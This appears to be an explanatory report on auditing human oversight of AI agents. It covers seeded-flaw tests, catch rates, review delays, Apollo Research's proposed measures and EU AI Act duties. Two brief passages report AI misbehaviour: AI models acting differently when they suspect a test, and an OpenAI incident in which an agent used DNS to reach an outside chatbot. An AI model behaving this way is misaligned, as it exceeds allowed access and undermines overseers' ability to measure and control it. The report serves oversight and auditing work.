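An outside auditor wants to know whether the larger office oversees its agent. According to the office's records, the reviewer has checked a sample of 300 actions every week for ten weeks, signed for all of them and found no errors. The records would look the same whether the agent had stopped making mistakes or the reviewer had stopped noticing them, so the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's signature.

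### Sign-offs and completion rates

People can easily sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because an automated process gave a low score. Both decisions carry the manager's name. An accounts manager might likewise investigate the day's three largest refunds and click through the other 57.

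Such clicks seem to be common in hiring. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it. If an auditor had asked these employers whether a person made the decisions, they might have honestly but wrongly said yes.

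A completion rate can mislead even if reviewers did every review they signed for. "100% reviewed" might refer to all 10,000 of the week's actions, the 300 in the sample or the 145 that a monitor flagged. The rate also leaves out any action missing from the log. The auditor can look for these gaps by picking any twenty payments from the bank statement. The office should be able to produce the agent's record of each one, and the reviewer's verdict on any that were in the review sample.

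Some companies might fail at the first step. A commentator in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have a policy on keeping logs, but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. The commentator also doesn't accept an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name and authority, the events that should make the reviewer step in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

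### Time, errors, reversals and tier changes

Time per item is harder to fake than a signature, but an average can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who finishes 60 items in two hours averages two minutes each, but may have spent 20 minutes on each of five difficult refunds and about 22 seconds on each of the other 55. The auditor should ask for the time spent on every item and for the payment system's record of which refunds the reviewer looked up.

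The number of errors found is ambiguous too. One week with no errors found means little. But at the agent's usual error rate, ten weekly samples should contain about 15 errors in total, and the chance that they contain none is less than one in a million. If the reviewer finds none in ten weeks, either the agent has improved a great deal or the reviewer is missing errors. A high count doesn't prove that the review is good either, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on finding errors may report misspelt names and still miss double refunds.

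The bank records reversed payments, and the reviewer can't write those records. But a customer may have found the mistake, so the auditor should match each reversal to the reviewer's earlier verdict. If the reviewer marked 15 refunds as wrong and the office reversed two, someone is reading the reports but the office is recovering little money. That may be reasonable if small refunds cost too much to recover and the office has fixed the cause instead.

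Changes to the tiers can show whether the review fixed the cause of a fault. If the reviewer finds the exchange-rate fault on Tuesday and the gateway starts holding foreign refunds on Thursday, the review has affected what the agent may do. A reliable agent may need no such change for months. It is more worrying if every change gives the agent more freedom and none follows a recorded finding. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, advises companies to log each time a reviewer challenges or overrides an automated decision, along with what the reviewer considered. An auditor could use those notes to trace a change back to what prompted it.

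All these records depend on how many mistakes the agent made, which nobody knows. Someone has to plant mistakes to find out what share the reviewer catches.

### Planting seeded flaws

The ICO suggests that companies consider "mystery shopping exercises", in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that human input is meaningful. Seeded flaws apply the same idea to an agent's log. The tester puts harmless fake errors among the real items and counts how many the reviewer catches.

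The tester can keep a flaw harmless by changing what the reviewer sees instead of what the agent does. For example, the tester can take a refund that reached the customer and add a fake line to the report showing that it failed and that the agent paid again. No money is at risk because there was no second payment. The bank record is genuine, so a reviewer who opens it will see that the first refund arrived. When the reviewer marks the item as wrong, the software reveals the test before anyone contacts the customer or the card processor. The tester also has to remove the fake lines from the accounts and exclude them from the count of real errors.

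Planted flaws should copy the agent's past mistakes and use ordinary names, amounts and explanations. An obvious fake, such as a $9,999 refund to "Test Customer", would show very little about how well the review works. The flaws should vary in difficulty, from an inflated amount that anyone can see in the report to a double refund that shows up only in the bank record. A few should extend over several steps, like the raw invoice rows in the auditor's file.

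The tester can plant a flaw in the reviewer's queue, which tests only the reviewer, or in the log, which also tests whether the monitor flags it or the sample includes it. Software should choose at random where the flaws go, and some should come late in a long session, when Anthropic's paid testers refused the fewest dangerous commands. Neither the reviewer nor anyone whose bonus depends on the score should run the test.

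Adding five flaws a week to the reviewer's weekly sample would give the larger office 60 in twelve weeks, but it would also raise the sample's share of errors from 0.5% to about 2%. People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common, so the reviewer may do better during the test than in an ordinary week. Adding fewer flaws would disturb the work less, but the office would wait longer for a useful result.

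A catch should count only if the reviewer marks the item as wrong, for the right reason, before the review is due. The tester should record "can't tell" answers separately. A reviewer who marked everything as wrong would catch all 60 flaws, so the score should also include the share of correct refunds that the reviewer rejected.

Afterwards, the tester shows the reviewers each flaw they missed and the evidence that would have exposed it. If all of them missed the double refunds, the remedy may be to show the bank record on the same screen. Punishing individuals for a few misses is a mistake, because reviewers who fear a bad score will start trying to spot the tests. Small differences between reviewers, such as catching 25 of 30 flaws rather than 20, may also be luck. Reviewers have to treat every item as real until the tester reveals that it was a test. Otherwise a manager who sees an alarming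 transfer may assume it is another test and ignore it.

### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60 seeded flaws, or 75%. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%, so the auditor can't tell whether the office meets an 80% target. At the same catch rate, the interval would run from 53% to 89% with 20 seeded flaws and from 69% to 80% with 200.

The overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught all 20 inflated amounts, 19 of 20 exchange-rate errors and only 6 of 20 double refunds. If double refunds are the agent's most common mistake, 30% is a better estimate of how well the review protects the office than 75%. With only 20 double refunds in the test, though, the interval runs from 15% to 52%.

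The score helps the auditor interpret the ten clean weeks. If the reviewers caught every error, ten clean weeks would be evidence against error rates above about 0.1%. If they catch 75% of errors, that limit rises to about 0.13%, still well below the agent's usual 0.5%, so the agent has probably improved. But if they catch only 10%, the limit is about 1%, and ten clean weeks are consistent with an agent that hasn't improved.

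If a monitor does the first reading, its misses count as well. Suppose it flags 90% of errors and people confirm 75% of those:

*0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, or 67.5% caught end to end*

Of the 50 errors the agent makes in a week, the office would catch about 34 and miss 16. Even if the monitor's 90% is exact, the combined catch rate could be between 57% and 76%, because the reviewers' rate is uncertain.

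Multiplying the monitor's catch rate by the reviewers' catch rate assumes that reviewers do as well on the errors the monitor flags as on the seeded ones. They may do better if the monitor mostly flags obvious errors. The tester can avoid this assumption by planting flaws in the log before the monitor reads it and counting how many the reviewers catch. A low count won't show whether the monitor or the reviewers missed the flaws, so the office also needs to plant some directly in the reviewers' queue.

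An office without a monitor will score badly on this test even if its sampling works as intended, because sampling is meant to expose faults that cause many errors. A reviewer who checks 299 of the week's 10,000 actions and catches 75% of the errors among them has about a 2% chance of finding a single flaw in the log. A fairer test would plant 100 flaws with the same cause in one week, which would give the reviewer about a 90% chance of catching at least one.

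### Airport screeners and clinical laboratories

US regulators already require tests of this kind in other fields. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside patient samples, or face sanctions.

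Both programmes measure detection, but Pistillo and colleagues cite no evidence that either improves it. The airport test might, because real weapons are rare and fake ones could keep screeners in the habit of looking. That benefit might fade when the tests stopped. Test scores are also of little use if nobody acts on them. In a 2016 report that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the TSA to ensure that its testing data were complete and to use them fully to improve screeners' training.

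The laboratory test has a different weakness. Staff who can tell which sample is the test may take extra care with it, even though they don't know the answer. A good result would then show that the laboratory can do the work properly, but not that it does so for every patient. An accounts office has the same problem if its manager hears that the auditor is planting flaws this week.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that, for this reason, tests with seeded flaws plausibly overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. People and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, which could affect an AI monitor as well as the agent. The auditor can compare the score on seeded flaws with the reviewer's record on real errors that come to light later. Suppose the monthly bank reconciliation lists eight double refunds that the reviewer had already checked, and the reviewer had marked only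 three as wrong. Eight cases are too few for a firm estimate, but if the rate stays far below 75% as more cases arrive, the seeded flaws are probably easier to spot than real errors.

Outside testers have planted failures in real transcripts to test AI companies' monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who read the transcripts those monitors flag. Anthropic's paid testers faced a similar test, but they were approving commands during other work, so we can't use their 13.6% score to judge how well specialists would do reading flagged transcripts.

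### Apollo's two measures

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose that AI companies report two measures of review, either to the government or in published safety reports. One is end-to-end detection. A company would plant flaws across all of its agents' activity and calculate the share that both monitors and people miss. The larger office's 67.5% catch rate is a 32.5% miss rate on this measure.

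Planting flaws across all activity also reveals actions that no monitor checks. If the office's monitor reads only 1,700 of the day's 2,000 actions, the end-to-end catch rate falls from 67.5% to about 57%, even though the monitor and the reviewers perform as well as before on the actions they see.

For decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many people override them. An office could test its escalate tier the same way with a fake request to change a supplier's bank details, as long as the software can't execute it.

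The other measure is the time to review and repair, which is the sum of three delays. The table gives OpenAI's timings from an incident it disclosed in September, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. A hypothetical example of a double refund shows how the measure works in an office.

| Delay | OpenAI's incident | A double refund |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to the flag | Up to 15 minutes | 9 hours |
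| From the flag to the start of review | 3 minutes | 40 hours |
| From the start of review to the repair | 2.5 hours, until OpenAI stopped the run | 48 hours, until the card processor returns the money |
| Total | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes | 97 hours |

A company that measured only the time until someone started reviewing would have reported 18 minutes for the OpenAI incident and missed almost 90% of the delay. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an agent within 30 minutes. Stopping this run took five times as long, but the published timings don't show whether OpenAI restricted the agent in the meantime.

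Stopping an agent doesn't bring back money it has already paid out, so the office should stop timing only once it has fixed the cause and either recovered the money or decided to write it off.

A surge of flags can make the delays much longer. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags and reviewers can process 50 a week, so clearing the backlog takes about 100 weeks. That assumes they have nothing else to review. If 50 ordinary flags also arrive every week, the backlog never shrinks, and even if the reviewers can process 60 a week, clearing it takes 500 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise in the delay could be a warning to governments that a company's reviewers can't keep up.

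However, the company's average might not show the rise. Suppose the reviewers take the newest 50 flags each week and finish each within two days. The average counts only finished cases, so it stays under two days while thousands of older flags wait. The auditor should ask how many flags are still open and how old the oldest one is.

Pistillo and colleagues also want independent or government assessors to examine the companies' reports, but access is a problem even for these assessors. The research organisation METR carried out what the paper calls the most extensive independent assessment so far, a study of Anthropic, but redactions removed most of the decisive evidence.

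### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only files invoices and reissues refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that also ranks job applicants probably is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on the duties of companies that use high-risk systems.

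Article 14, on human oversight, mostly concerns design. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, overrule or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

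The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. They must also identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.

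The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a "deployer", a company that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. None of these articles sets a read rate, a deadline for reading the log or a minimum catch rate, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

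These duties don't apply yet. The EU has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to the high-risk rules the law's most consequential change. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules apply to systems in listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

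Some commentators think the Act requires more than its text spells out. *Article 14 at runtime*, a European Commission forum post promoting an open-source oversight tool, argues that "a log file nobody reads" does not satisfy a plain reading of Article 14, because oversight has to be effective. The post calls for a recorded decision on every consequential action an agent takes. Remy Wehrung replied that records of an agent's actions are necessary, but that the company should first justify the permissions it gave the agent. Wehrung also warned that oversight of every tool call could turn into "permanent suspicion".

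The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives the post some support, but that article concerns what overseers must be able to do. Someone who wanted to challenge an unread log would probably have a better case under Article 26. If the provider's instructions call for a weekly log review and nobody does it, the deployer hasn't monitored the system as instructed. If the instructions rely on live monitoring instead, leaving the log unread might not break any rule.

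*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It attributes many failures to unclear roles or to the way people exercise oversight. On this view, the log should also record what the reviewer did. This would help an auditor, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require it for most systems.

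Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof that review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect its errors and overrule them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it with reviewers who catch nothing. The test is expensive, needs expertise in psychology, and may need repeating after a software update or staff change.

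Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Seeded flaws are a fairly easy empirical test to run on refunds, because the bank record shows whether the reviewer was right. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair decision is, so a tester can't easily plant an unfair rejection that every reviewer should recognise.
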